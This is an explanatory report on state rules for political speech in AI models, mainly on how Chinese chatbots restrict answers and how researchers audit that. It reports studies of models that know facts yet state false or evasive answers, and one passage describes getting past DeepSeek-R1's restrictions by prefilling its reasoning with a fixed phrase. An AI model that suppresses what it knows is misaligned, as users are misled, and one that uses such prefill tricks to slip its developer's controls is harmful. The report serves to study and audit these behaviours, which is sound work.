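The First Amendment to the US Constitution is probably the main reason the order covers only government purchases. It bars the government from restricting speech, and American courts are especially hostile to laws that favour a political viewpoint. A law requiring every chatbot to be "neutral" would require officials to decide which views were neutral. The government has more freedom as a customer, but it still can't use its money to control everything a supplier says. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society*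 (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups receiving public funds to adopt the government's position on prostitution as their own. OMB's guidance partly avoids the First Amendment problem because it expressly doesn't govern agencies' regulation of AI that others use.

The order could still influence models that the public uses. Like a Chinese developer that exports its model, a company that sells to both the government and the public might find it cheaper to maintain one model than two. But it could serve both markets more easily than the Chinese developer, because OMB allows adjustments such as custom instructions, which could change the government's version without changing the weights.

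### Russia's values check

In late July 2026, President Putin signed Russia's first law devoted to AI, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, had passed the bill through all three readings in two days, according to the technology outlet CNews (2026). The law covers "large foundation models", defined as general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters. This threshold is low, since DeepSeek's V4 Flash has 284 billion.

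Russia's final AI law is narrower than an early draft that would have regulated the whole AI market, according to *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a briefing from the Russian law firm Pepeliaev Group. The law creates two kinds of officially recognised model, "sovereign" and "national". For either status, Russian citizens or public bodies must control the developer, and the model must run in Russian-owned data centres inside the country. The developer also needs official confirmation that the model complies with Russian law and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Such values, listed in a 2022 presidential decree, include patriotism, strong families and historical memory, and are about as open-ended as China's core socialist values.

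The check is voluntary. It affects only models whose developers seek one of the two statuses, the news site SecurityLab (2026) reported in August. *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Denuo, describes the law as mainly an incentive for developers. Confirmation would give developers access to state support and government contracts, according to the business outlet BFM.ru (2026). Pepeliaev Group adds that developers of recognised models may train them, without infringing copyright, on works that they obtained lawfully or that are freely accessible.

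Nobody can obtain either status yet, because these provisions take effect on 1 March 2027. In August, officials and companies were discussing a role for independent testing laboratories, according to the radio station Govorit Moskva (2026). In October, a presidential official, Tatyana Matveeva, told a conference that the detailed rules were still being written, according to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026). The digital ministry published a draft decree on the procedure on 30 November, according to the independent broadcaster TV Rain (2026). How strict the check will be depends on the final decree and on how the testers apply it, such as whether they ask only a few questions about family life or also ask about the war in Ukraine.

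The check may also become less voluntary. Pepeliaev Group notes that the law allows recognised models to be made compulsory in certain areas. Organisations already using other models there could keep them until September 2032, according to the technology site LINUX.ORG.RU (2026). If the government required recognised models in schools, for example, every developer selling to schools would have to pass the values check.

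The developer of a "sovereign" model must be able to reproduce the entire development process, including training. A "national" model can use foreign components if they have an open-source licence. This suggests that a Russian company could take open weights from a Chinese developer, fine-tune them, run the result in Moscow and apply for national status. The model might then combine political restrictions inherited from the Chinese weights with those the company added to pass the Russian check. It is unclear whether the law permits this, because the government has not yet listed which characteristics of a model a Russian company must control.

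### A difference of degree or of kind

These comparisons are relevant to a dispute about how unusual China's rules are. Some argue that every state restricts speech and China merely restricts different things, while others argue that testing models for loyalty to a political system before release is fundamentally different from other states' restrictions.

Much in the rules themselves supports the first view. Germany imprisons people for denying a historical fact. The American order is explicitly about ideology, and it lets the administration in office decide what counts as a dogma. A supplier that depends on federal contracts has reason to avoid answers that officials would dislike, whichever party is in power. Western law also restricts many of the 31 risks in the Chinese standard, such as defamation, discrimination and copyright infringement. Vague drafting is not unique to China either.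 Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues criticise the EU for broad hate speech rules and poorly defined provisions on "systemic risk".

Their ranking also treats the matter as one of degree, since it puts all six jurisdictions on a single scale. A higher score means stronger protection for speech:

| Jurisdiction | Score |
|---|---|
| United States | 93.8% |
| European Union | 91.3% |
| Brazil | 85.8% |
| South Korea | 70.0% |
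| India | 58.5% |
| China | 12.0% |

The gap between India's score and China's is larger than the gap between India's and the United States'. That makes China an outlier, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because a single number can't show whether China's rules are much stricter or of a different type. The scores also combine political speech with subjects like copyright, and they reflect the judgement of an organisation that campaigns for free speech. They date from October 2025, before OMB's guidance and the EU's new bans, and they don't cover Russia.

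The first argument that China's rules differ in kind from European ones is that they protect different things. The European bans protect people from sexual abuse, and section 130 protects the memory of murdered people and the public peace. A German chatbot can call the chancellor incompetent and the constitution a mistake without violating either. China's Article 4 protects the state itself, including its image, and has no exception for true statements.

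The second argument concerns timing. A German court judges a statement after it is made, and the speaker can defend it. A Chinese developer has to show in advance that its model won't make certain statements, so most of them never appear and nobody can contest their omission. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers can find and count deleted social media posts, whereas only the user who asked sees a model's refusal. A restriction on a model also affects private tasks, such as drafting a letter or translating a leaflet, that social network moderators never touched.

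The objection to China's pre-release testing is to the subject of the tests. Few people would object to a government that tested whether a model helps with building a bomb, and the EU's rules in effect require suppliers to have safeguards in place before they sell a system, so pre-release testing can't be the whole difference. The Chinese rules also require a service to uphold certain values as well as avoid certain content, but an affirmative duty isn't enough to explain the objection either. "Truth-seeking" is also an affirmative duty, and most people would want a model to fulfil it.

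Liu and colleagues tested whether Chinese models refuse political requests simply because they are more cautious than other models. They kept the request constant and changed only its setting, from China to a foreign democracy or a fictional country. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China, which general caution wouldn't explain. This is good evidence that the restrictions follow one country's political concerns. It doesn't show that the law caused them, as the researchers acknowledge, because models from different countries also differ in their training data and their developers' choices.

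It also doesn't prove a difference in kind, because a model adapted to German law would presumably treat denial of the Holocaust more strictly than denial of other atrocities, which would also reflect one country's history. A more telling test is whether a rule suppresses true statements about the government in power. China's rule does this, or at least allows regulators to demand it. Germany's Section 130 does not, and OMB's truth-seeking principle prohibits such suppression on paper.

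The second view is stronger on balance, but for a narrower reason than its supporters sometimes give. Only China requires public chatbots to pass a political test before launch that true statements can fail. The United States sets political conditions only for the models its government buys, so a company can decline the contract and sell the same model to everyone else. Russia's values check might turn out to be as political as China's, but for now a developer can refuse it and stay in business. That may change, because Russian law already allows for making recognised models compulsory for some uses.

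People outside China have a stake in this whichever view is right. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* covers a study by the Oversight Board, the quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The board warned that developers who take no precautions could be "extending illegitimate restrictions on freedom of expression globally". A German who dislikes section 130 can vote for a party that would repeal it, but has no say over Article 4 of the Chinese Measures, which could still affect the chatbot they use if it runs on Chinese weights.

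## How the rules are built into a model and its service

A company that runs a Chinese chatbot can restrict its answer to a question like "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" at seven points. Three come before release, when the company selects the training text, fine-tunes the model on chosen answers and rewards some answers over others. The other four are part of the service and don't affect a downloaded copy of the model.

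| Layer | What goes in | What comes out | What the user sees | In the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Everything the developer collects | The text left after filtering | A vague or invented answer | Yes, as a gap |
| Fine-tuning | Questions with approved answers | A model that imitates those answers | A refusal or an official-line answer | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own answers, with scores | A model that favours high-scoring answers | The same, for more wordings of the question | Yes |
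| Hidden instruction | The operator's text plus the question | An answer that follows the operator's text | Often nothing unusual | No |
| Input filter | The question | A pass or a block | An immediate error message | No |
| Web search | Search terms | Selected sources, or a block | One-sided sources, or an error after the search | No |
| Output filter | The answer as the model writes it | A pass or a block | An answer that appears and then vanishes | No |

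### Filtered training text

The first layer limits which facts a model can learn. Gaps in the training data can come from the developer's own filtering or from earlier state censorship. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) calls the effect of state censorship "censorship bias". A model trained on the text that survives censorship may be less likely to reflect the views that censors routinely prohibit.

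Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, consider it effectively impossible to remove all forbidden material from training data at modern scale. They add that a model can also produce forbidden statements by making things up.

Removing banned speech from the training text also makes it harder to censor, because software needs examples of such speech to recognise it. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes this problem for governments that train censorship systems on data from platforms they have already censored. Foreign posts can only partly replace the missing examples, since people on Chinese platforms use different coded language from people on X or Facebook. A developer therefore has some reason to leave accounts of 1989 in the training text and restrict the model's answers later.

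### Approved answers and rewards

Companies reveal little about the approved answers they use in fine-tuning. Yu (2024), in *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, compared the technical reports of several Chinese developers and found that DeepSeek emphasized safety training the most. The company collected data on "various sensitive topics", and a group of twenty people wrote test cases with varied phrasing so that rewording a question would not trick the model.

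Identically worded refusals are one sign of this layer. DeepSeek's chatbot gave Ablove and colleagues the same English refusal 36 times, and R1 gave Naseh and colleagues that same sentence when they asked about Tiananmen Square.

Trained answers also vary between attempts. In tests by Ablove and colleagues, questions that drew such a refusal at least once did so in about three of five attempts on average. They also asked Alibaba's Qwen chatbot five times, in Chinese, why Qin Gang had lost his post as foreign minister. One answer described a "normal cadre rotation exchange", while the other four mentioned "lifestyle issues" and a reported affair. One would expect this variation if training makes an approved answer more likely but not certain.

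Reinforcement learning can extend the behaviour to questions for which nobody wrote an example. For R1, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the company trained a separate scoring model on 106,000 prompts whose responses carried the label "safe" or "unsafe". R1 then wrote 16 answers to each training question. If answer *i* receives the score rᵢ, the pressure on it is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 scores) / (standard deviation of the 16 scores)

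A positive value makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose that one of 16 answers about Tiananmen Square avoids the killings and scores 1, while the other 15 describe them and score 0. The evasive answer gets a value of about +3.9 and each of the others about −0.26. If all 16 describe the killings, they all score the same and the model doesn't change. Rewards can therefore only strengthen an answer that the model already gives occasionally, which is why a developer would normally fine-tune first.

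It isn't certain that DeepSeek used these rewards to encourage political caution. Its published list of safety problems has four headings: discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics. The idea that it also rewarded political caution is an inference from the Chinese standard, which tests a model's raw output, and from R1's answers.

### How R1 answers a restricted question

R1 normally writes out its reasoning between two markers and then gives its answer. Naseh and colleagues found that on restricted questions it typically left the space between the markers empty and gave a stock response. They collected 10,030 English questions that triggered this behaviour. The response followed the official line in 97.3% of cases and was a refusal in the other 2.7%. Refusals were more common for questions written by a language model (7.8%) than for questions from Twitter (1.0%).

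These percentages describe only the restricted answers. The researchers discarded every question that R1 answered normally, so the percentages don't show how often R1 restricts an answer.

There are at least two possible reasons for the missing reasoning, though both are guesses. DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned R1 on examples with and without reasoning, and the approved political answers may have been among those without. Alternatively, the safety score may have discouraged reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the scoring model judged the reasoning as well as the final answer, so several paragraphs of reasoning about 1989 would have given it more to mark as unsafe than an empty reasoning section.

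DeepSeek's R1 and V3 come from the same pretrained base model and differ only in their later training. When Naseh and colleagues gave V3 the same 10,030 questions, it restricted 1,344 of its answers, or about 13%. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers had chosen questions that R1 gave restricted answers to. But a gap this large is hard to explain by pretraining text that both models share, so most of R1's restriction probably came from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both.

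### Hidden instructions

The operator of a service can add its own text to every conversation before the user's question. The model processes this text along with the question, so an instruction such as "follow the government's position on territorial disputes" can change the answer without any training. The operator can rewrite the instruction in minutes, and users normally can't see it.

DeepSeek has published a political instruction of this kind, addressed to a model that reviews the chatbot's answers. In the company's own service, software compares each question with a list of keywords. If there is a match, it sends V3 the question, R1's answer and eleven safety standards. The second is that answers "should comply with relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". V3 reports any violations, and the service can then retract the answer. The instruction doesn't mention Tiananmen Square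 or any other event, so what counts as a violation depends on what V3 learned in training.

DeepSeek-AI tested this system on 1,120 questions about general safety. It reduced the share of unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5% but raised the share of refusals from 5.6% to 27.3%. *DeepSeek-R1* advises companies that run the model themselves to build a similar system and adapt the standards, so a foreign company could copy the design and omit the rule about local policies.

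### Filters in five chatbot services

The most detailed evidence on service filters comes from the study that Ablove and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, for 240 in all. In March 2025 they asked each question five times on Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen, with web search switched on.

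A program typed the questions and saved what appeared on the screen. The researchers also recorded and decrypted the data passing between the browser and the company's server. By comparing the two, they could tell whether a service had blocked the question, stopped after a web search or removed an answer the model had already begun.

| Service | Questions blocked at least once, of 240 | Most common place of blocking | Share of its blocks there |
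|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | Output | 79% |
| Kimi | 117 | Output | 53% |
| DeepSeek | 88 | Output | 62% |
| Qwen | 62 | Input | 74% |
| Doubao | 14 | Input | 89% |

The question about Tiananmen Square rarely reached the model. DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen all blocked it at the input in both forms of Chinese. They did the same with "What does 'May 35th' mean?", a reference to 4 June, the date of the killings. Each of these four services blocked the same questions at the input in all five attempts. Every question blocked there contained at least one combination of keywords that triggered the filter by itself, so the filters probably react more to particular words than to the meaning of a question.

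Output filters were much less consistent. Of 349 questions that the researchers counted as blocked at the output, only 29 were blocked there in all five attempts. An output filter reacts to what the model writes, which varies between attempts. A harmless question can also trigger it. When asked "Who is the leader of China?", Qwen's model named Xi Jinping and described his position, and the service then replaced the answer with a content warning. DeepSeek's service repeatedly blocked its answers to the same question.

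DeepSeek and Qwen often sent the browser almost an entire answer before blocking it. In those cases the model had produced the information and only the service withheld it, so someone running the downloaded weights might have received the full answer.

The filters also affect people outside China. The researchers connected from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan and found no differences in how the services implemented blocking. The companies update their services often, so the results describe the services only as they were in early 2025. The questions were meant to trigger blocking, so the counts are a poor measure of how often it occurs in everyday use.

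### Web search

Search adds another place to restrict an answer. Baidu-Chat sometimes stopped before sending any search results to the browser. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi sometimes stopped after sending the results but before the model had written anything, and Kimi did this 121 times.

Searching can also make a later block more likely. Excluding questions blocked at the input, DeepSeek completed its answer 88% of the time when it skipped the search but only 22% of the time when it searched. Its results included Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, which the Great Firewall blocks in mainland China, and details from such pages may have triggered the output filter. DeepSeek may also have searched more often on sensitive questions. Baidu-Chat completed 65% of its answers after a full search, so searching doesn't have the same effect in every service.

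A service can restrict an answer less visibly by choosing which sources it uses. Baidu-Chat returned links to Baidu's own site 45% of the time, and 22% of Doubao's results came from ByteDance's news platform. The companies may prefer their own products, but those pages also have to comply with Chinese content law.

Online sources about a recent event may be removed before a chatbot can search for them. China Media Project describes a street protest at which the authorities beat demonstrators with truncheons. Videos and comments about the protest quickly disappeared from social media, and by 5 August the microblogging site Weibo was blocking searches about it. A chatbot that searched only Chinese sites would find little about the protest, even if it had no filter of its own.

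### Suppressed facts and missing facts

When a model refuses a question, asking in another language sometimes shows whether it has learned the facts. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, put 32 sensitive questions about China to GLM-Z1, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. In English it answered all of them accurately and in detail, including those about Tiananmen Square, but in Chinese it refused questions about the same subject. The facts were evidently in the weights, and the language of the question determined whether the model stated them.

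Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested this more systematically. They wanted to evaluate lie detectors on models that researchers had not trained to give false answers but that gave them anyway, so they used restricted Chinese models. They wrote 90 questions on 12 sensitive topics, compiled more than 1,500 relevant facts from an American model's answers, and had a second model check each fact. Then they counted how many of the facts two Qwen3 models mentioned.

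The smaller model originally gave 26% of the facts across ten answers per question. After fine-tuning on examples of honest behaviour unrelated to the sensitive topics, it gave 73%. The examples contained none of the missing facts, so the model must already have learned them. The researchers also ruled out Western models as the source of the facts, since examples written by the restricted models themselves generally worked better than examples written by Western ones.

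The models could also identify many of their own false answers. When the researchers showed a model its own answer, presented as another system's work, and asked whether it was accurate, the model's judgments were almost as good as those of an unrestricted American model. The models were less reliable when asked directly whether their last answer had been inaccurate. The smaller Qwen3 model answered yes to that question more often after true answers than after false ones.

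This is strong evidence of suppression, but not for every fact or every topic. The researchers favoured questions that the models sometimes answered correctly, which makes it more likely that the models had learned the facts. No technique removed all the false answers. The 27% of facts that the models never stated may still have been suppressed, or the models may never have learned them.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared the internal activity of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with that of a Llama model from Meta. They trained a program to break down each model's activity into features, which are recurring patterns that often correspond to a recognisable subject or behaviour. Some features appeared in both models and others in only one.

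One feature found only in Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature made Qwen write something close to propaganda, and weakening it made the answer more truthful. The same changes had almost no effect on Llama.

The researchers found a similar feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. This model is a small derivative built on Qwen3-8B rather than the full R1, so the feature could have come from Alibaba's weights and isn't fully independent confirmation. Llama had its own feature for American exceptionalism, although it appeared less reliably when the researchers repeated the analysis. They make no claim about where any of these features came from, so the result locates a political restriction but doesn't show that a developer put it there on purpose.

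Frank tried to remove the restriction from four models by deleting the internal signal that distinguished politically sensitive questions from ordinary ones. He concluded that in three of them the facts were separate from the restriction. The evidence is weak, because accurate answers from those three rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32, and one of the models was Microsoft's.

The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, began to confuse events, replacing Tiananmen Square with Pearl Harbor. Frank took this to mean that the model's facts and its restriction were entangled. But Jiralerspong and Bricken got more truthful answers from the same model by weakening a single feature. The confusion may therefore be due more to the imprecision of Frank's method than to how Qwen stores its facts.

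A model can recognise a sensitive subject without restricting it. *How Alignment Routes* (2026), a follow-up to Frank's study, reports that a simple classifier could tell from a model's internal activity whether a question was politically sensitive. The classifier was right 94% to 99% of the time in all four models tested, even on topics left out of its training. But the models answered very differently. In Frank's Chinese-language tests, 88% of the answers from Zhipu's GLM-4 were accurate, while 94% of those from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 contained propaganda. Later training probably determines what a model does after it recognises the subject.

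### What a copy inherits

Someone who downloads Qwen3 gets both the suppressed facts and the training that suppresses them. Further training can bring the facts out, sometimes by accident. Casademunt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary chat data, with no special emphasis on honesty, made the answers more truthful. Honesty fell when they used the same questions with answers written by DeepSeek. The fine-tuning could not have restored facts that were missing from the pretraining text.

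In distillation, a student model can't learn a fact from a teacher that always suppresses it, so what the student can say about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown depends on its own base model. A student built on Llama could still draw on accounts in Meta's pretraining text, although distillation data with answers that repeat the official line might teach it to suppress them.

If a company pretrained a new model entirely on a restricted model's output, facts that the restricted model had only suppressed would be missing from the new model's weights, so honesty training could not recover them.

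## How political restrictions in a model are measured

To audit a language model, researchers ask it a list of questions and score the answers. They have to choose the topics, questions, languages and scoring method, as well as which copy of the model to test and which other models to compare it with. Any of these choices can make the same model look heavily restricted or hardly restricted.

### Choosing topics

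It is better to choose test topics from evidence of what a government suppresses, because an auditor who picks them from memory will probably end up with Tiananmen Square, Taiwan and a few others. Pan and Xu took their 145 questions from three sources: events that China had censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China blocked individually before it blocked the whole Chinese edition in 2015. Naseh and colleagues drew up 96 categories from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and that China Digital Times, a bilingual media organisation, had archived.

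Lists of political test questions go out of date. Pan and Xu compiled theirs in June 2023, so it has no question about Qin Gang, who lost his post as China's foreign minister a month later. They advise other researchers to update the list.

An auditor also needs less sensitive topics as controls. Pan and Xu marked 30 of their 145 questions as less sensitive, after checking that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, had information on them. One of the 30 is about Xi Jinping, though he was the individual who came up most often among the questions that R1 restricted in Naseh and colleagues' study. If a model also restricts its answers to some of the controls, comparing them with its answers to the sensitive questions will understate how restricted the model is.

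### Why a raw refusal rate misleads

Pan and Xu worded their questions neutrally, nearly always as "Please tell me about" a person or event. Frank wrote questions at four levels, from neutral to provocative, to separate the effect of topic from the effect of tone. Microsoft's Phi-4 refused only sharply worded questions, such as one that called Xi an authoritarian dictator, while the Chinese models that refused did so even when asked simply what happened at Tiananmen Square.

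Models may also refuse a question because it is harmful, whether or not it is politically sensitive. Before writing their own questions, Naseh and colleagues examined an existing set of 1,156 on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. R1 restricted its answers to many of them, but OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83%, and many of the prompts were unsafe requests with a Chinese setting. R1's refusal rate on this set would therefore mostly reflect ordinary safety training rather than political censorship.

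Safety software can also flag an accurate account of a political event, such as a massacre, because it describes violence, whichever government was responsible. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged Chinese sensitive topics more often than any other category, and that the most common reason was violence.

To isolate refusals peculiar to R1 ("local" censorship) from those that most models share ("global" censorship), Naseh and colleagues filtered their questions in three steps:

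1. They collected candidate questions, 1,164 of them written by GPT-4o and the rest from Twitter and Reddit.
2. They put the candidates to o3-mini-high, GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and discarded every question that at least one of these models flagged as unsafe or harmful.
3. They gave the remaining questions to R1 and kept only those that it restricted, about 10,030 in all.

The last step removed every question that R1 answered normally, so R1's restriction rate on the English set is 100%. This complicates the researchers' comparison of languages. When they translated the questions, the rate was 99.6% in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. No language could have had a higher rate than English, and some of the drop may be due to chance, since R1's answers vary between attempts. Asking the English questions again would have shown how much of the drop was due to chance.

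Comparing average refusal rates between small groups of models can also be unreliable. Liu and colleagues gave four Chinese and four American models 58 harmful political requests and 58 non-political ones of similar severity. The difference between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. But when the researchers reassigned the labels "Chinese" and "American" in all 70 possible ways, about a quarter of the assignments gave a result at least that large. The difference disappeared without GPT-4o and Gemini.

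### The matched-pair gap

A more reliable method is to use matched pairs of questions that differ only in whether the topic is restricted. Liu and colleagues, for example, used requests that were identical except for their setting. Moonshot's Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a lawful petition in a Canadian city, but refused when the city was Chinese.

These pairs are nearly identical, but the method doesn't work for history, because there is no Canadian version of the 1989 killings. Frank therefore paired Chinese events with real ones elsewhere, matching Tiananmen Square with Kent State, the American university where soldiers shot student protesters in 1970, and the Uyghur camps with the American internment of people of Japanese descent. The historical pairs match less closely. Soldiers killed four students at Kent State and far more people in Beijing, so a model might treat the two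 questions differently for reasons unrelated to Chinese rules. As a check, Frank gave all 64 questions to a Gemini model, which answered every one neutrally.

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) tests whether removing the political content from a prompt makes a model refuse less often. If it does, that content probably caused some of the refusals.

Suppose an auditor gives each answer an openness score, where 0 is a refusal, 1 an official-line answer, 2 an omission and 3 a full answer. If cᵢ is the score for the control question in pair *i* and rᵢ the score for the restricted-topic question, the matched-pair gap over *n* pairs is

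G = mean(c) − mean(r) = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − rᵢ)

The scores in this table are invented:

| Restricted topic / control | Model A: restricted | Model A: control | Model B: restricted | Model B: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiananmen Square / Kent State | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Uyghur camps / Japanese American internment | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Tibet / Western Sahara | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Internet censorship in China / in Turkey | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
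| **Mean** | **1.0** | **3.0** | **1.0** | **1.25** |

Model A treats Chinese subjects differently, while Model B is cautious about violent or disputed subjects in general. Both have a mean score of 1.0 on the restricted-topic questions, but A scores 3.0 on the comparison questions and B scores 1.25, so A's gap is 2.0 and B's is 0.25. A raw refusal rate would make B look more restricted, because B refuses half of the restricted-topic questions and A refuses a quarter.

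The scale counts an official-line answer as more open than a refusal. This is a judgement, because a false answer may mislead a reader more than silence would. An auditor can check whether it affects the result by scoring answers only as full or not full. In the example, this makes A's gap 100 percentage points and B's 25, so A's gap is still larger.

Four pairs are far too few for a real audit. The 95% confidence interval for A's gap runs from about 0.7 to 3.3. Frank first tested a large group of models on eight pairs and then repeated the test on 32. The gap for Moonshot's Kimi K2 fell from 88 percentage points to 9. Baidu's Ernie seemed to restrict the control questions 50 points more than the Chinese questions in the first test, but it restricted the Chinese questions 74 points more in the larger one. Repeating each question, as Pan and Xu did in 100 separate conversations, averages out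 the variation between attempts but doesn't make up for too few topics.

A gap in refusal rates should also be compared with the same gap in other models. In Liu and colleagues' English test, the Chinese models refused 86.1% of requests set in China and 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy, a gap of 62 points. The American models refused 22.9% and 0%, a gap of 23 points. The difference between the two gaps, about 39 points, is a better estimate of what is distinctive about the Chinese models.

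### Choosing languages and a copy of the model

Testing in only one language can hide a restriction. When Liu and colleagues repeated their test of the Chinese models in Chinese, 23% of the answers deflected the request, for example by directing the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. An auditor who counted only explicit refusals would therefore have missed many restricted answers in Chinese. Other parts of the study also used French, which helps show whether a change is specific to Chinese.

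Models from outside China can also answer differently in Chinese. In a study reported by Fortune (2026), Claude Sonnet's Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than its English answer 68.8% of the time. An auditor who tests a Chinese model in Chinese should therefore test the comparison models in Chinese too.

The auditor then has to choose which copy of the model to question:

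| Copy | What can affect the answers |
|---|---|
| The developer's app | Weights, hidden instructions, web search and service filters |
| The developer's interface for programmers | Weights and any filters or instructions the developer adds |
| Another company's hosted copy | Weights and that company's filters, instructions and settings |
| Downloaded weights | Weights and the auditor's own settings |

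Whether a study tests a hosted service or the model's weights affects how it should treat error messages. Liu and colleagues counted a block by the platform as a refusal, which makes sense in an audit of a service but would overstate the restriction in the weights. Frank found several of Alibaba's Qwen interfaces unusable because they returned too many errors. Platform filters also affect results for models from non-Chinese companies. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* reports that Google's Gemini refused far more questions about political figures with its default safety filters on than with the adjustable ones off.

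### Scoring the answers

Keyword scoring is the simplest method. Pan and Xu's annotators read a sample of answers and listed the phrases that models typically used to refuse. Pan and Xu used these phrases, together with a limit of 100 characters, to identify refusals. The method takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but it misses omissions, unusually worded refusals and answers that repeat the official line.

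They therefore also measured length and accuracy. A short answer may leave out information, but length is weak evidence of this, since GPT-4o wrote much longer answers than every other model even on the less sensitive questions. To measure accuracy, they listed the key parts of a correct answer. An answer about Gao Yu, for instance, had to say that she is a journalist who was arrested.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* infers the source of a refusal from its wording. It attributes error messages and refusals repeated word for word to a filter, and more varied refusals to training. This method isn't reliable for DeepSeek, because R1's weights can produce the same stock sentence repeatedly without a filter.

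Human coders can recognise evasions that no keyword would catch, but they are slow and they disagree. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of answers on which two coders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% of answers and chance alone would produce 50%, kappa is 0.8. When two people coded 128 Chinese-language answers for Frank, kappa was 1.0 for refusals, 0.79 for propaganda, 0.68 for accuracy and only 0.40 for evasion. Human coding is therefore least dependable for some of the subtler restrictions that keywords miss.

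A judge model can follow written instructions to score thousands of answers. Researchers validate the judge by comparing its scores with those of people who coded a sample without seeing them. Agreement between the people provides a benchmark. Liu and colleagues did this with 480 answers. Agreement (kappa) was 0.94 between their AI coders' consensus and the human coding, and 0.89 between the two people. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) cites values of 0.81 to 0.91 for a judge that Taiwan AI Labs used to score propaganda.

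A judge that recognises refusals well may still be poor at recognising evasions. Frank had Gemini classify 96 answers from models whose internal activity he had altered. Gemini labelled 43 as evasive, but a human coder agreed on only 14 of them and considered most of the other 29 partly factual, generic or accurate. If a judge wrongly labels answers as evasive mainly on Chinese topics, it will exaggerate the matched-pair gap, so the validation sample should include answers to the control questions too. Some models can't serve as judges because they refuse to classify answers about sensitive Chinese subjects.

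### Auditing without an agreed standard of truth

Because many political questions have no agreed answer, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, proposed measuring how far a model's answers on one subject differ from other models' answers. They used GPT-4o to write 100 questions on topics sensitive in China, then put the questions to eight systems. These included two versions of DeepSeek-R1, one from DeepSeek and one on Amazon's cloud service, as well as Claude, Mistral and Llama models.

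They compared the answers in two ways. One used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. For each question, they calculated the average distance between each system's answer and the others'. Across the 100 questions, this distance averaged 0.056 for DeepSeek's own version of R1 and 0.023 for the other systems.

The other method used a judge model to score each answer from 1, for a neutral answer, to 10, for complete censorship. If sᵢ is the score of the model under audit on question *i*, its deviation is

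D = medianᵢ (sᵢ − median of the other models' scores on question i)

Medians suit this scale because the step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as the step from 8 to 9. DeepSeek's version deviated by 6 points with GPT-5.2 as the judge and by 7 with a Gemini model, while the others typically deviated by zero. On 100 questions about sensitive American issues, neither method found a significant deviation for R1, so a general difference in style or caution doesn't explain the result.

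The researchers also audited each of the eight systems in turn. On the Chinese questions, only DeepSeek's version of R1 stood out. On the American questions, the embedding method flagged Claude and Meta's chatbot, but neither judge did. Embedding distance can reflect style as well as content, so Arbabi and Kerschbaum recommend screening with embeddings first and then confirming with a judge.

The two judges often scored the same answer differently. On the Chinese questions, their agreement (kappa) was 0.85 on the ten-point scale but only 0.39 on a four-point scale. Both still found, on every scale, that DeepSeek's version deviated. A finding about a model can therefore be more reliable than the scores for individual answers.

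R1 on Amazon's service did not deviate from the other systems on the Chinese questions. Its mean distance from them was 0.0286, almost the same as Claude's 0.0285. This is puzzling because Naseh and colleagues had found the restriction in the version of R1 distributed for local use, so one would expect it to appear on Amazon's service too. Arbabi and Kerschbaum conclude that an audit should specify which deployment of a model it tested.

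DeepSeek's service filters could explain some of the difference between the two versions, but not why Amazon's copy lacked a restriction that is in the weights. Amazon may have used different instructions or settings. Naseh and colleagues got past R1's restrictions on 97.9% of their questions by starting its reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking" and repeating the phrase if necessary. A host whose software always made R1 begin by reasoning might therefore weaken the restriction unintentionally. Testing this guess would require putting the same questions to DeepSeek's service, Amazon's service and the downloaded weights, and recording the exact text each copy received.

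### Does "neutral" mean "Western"?

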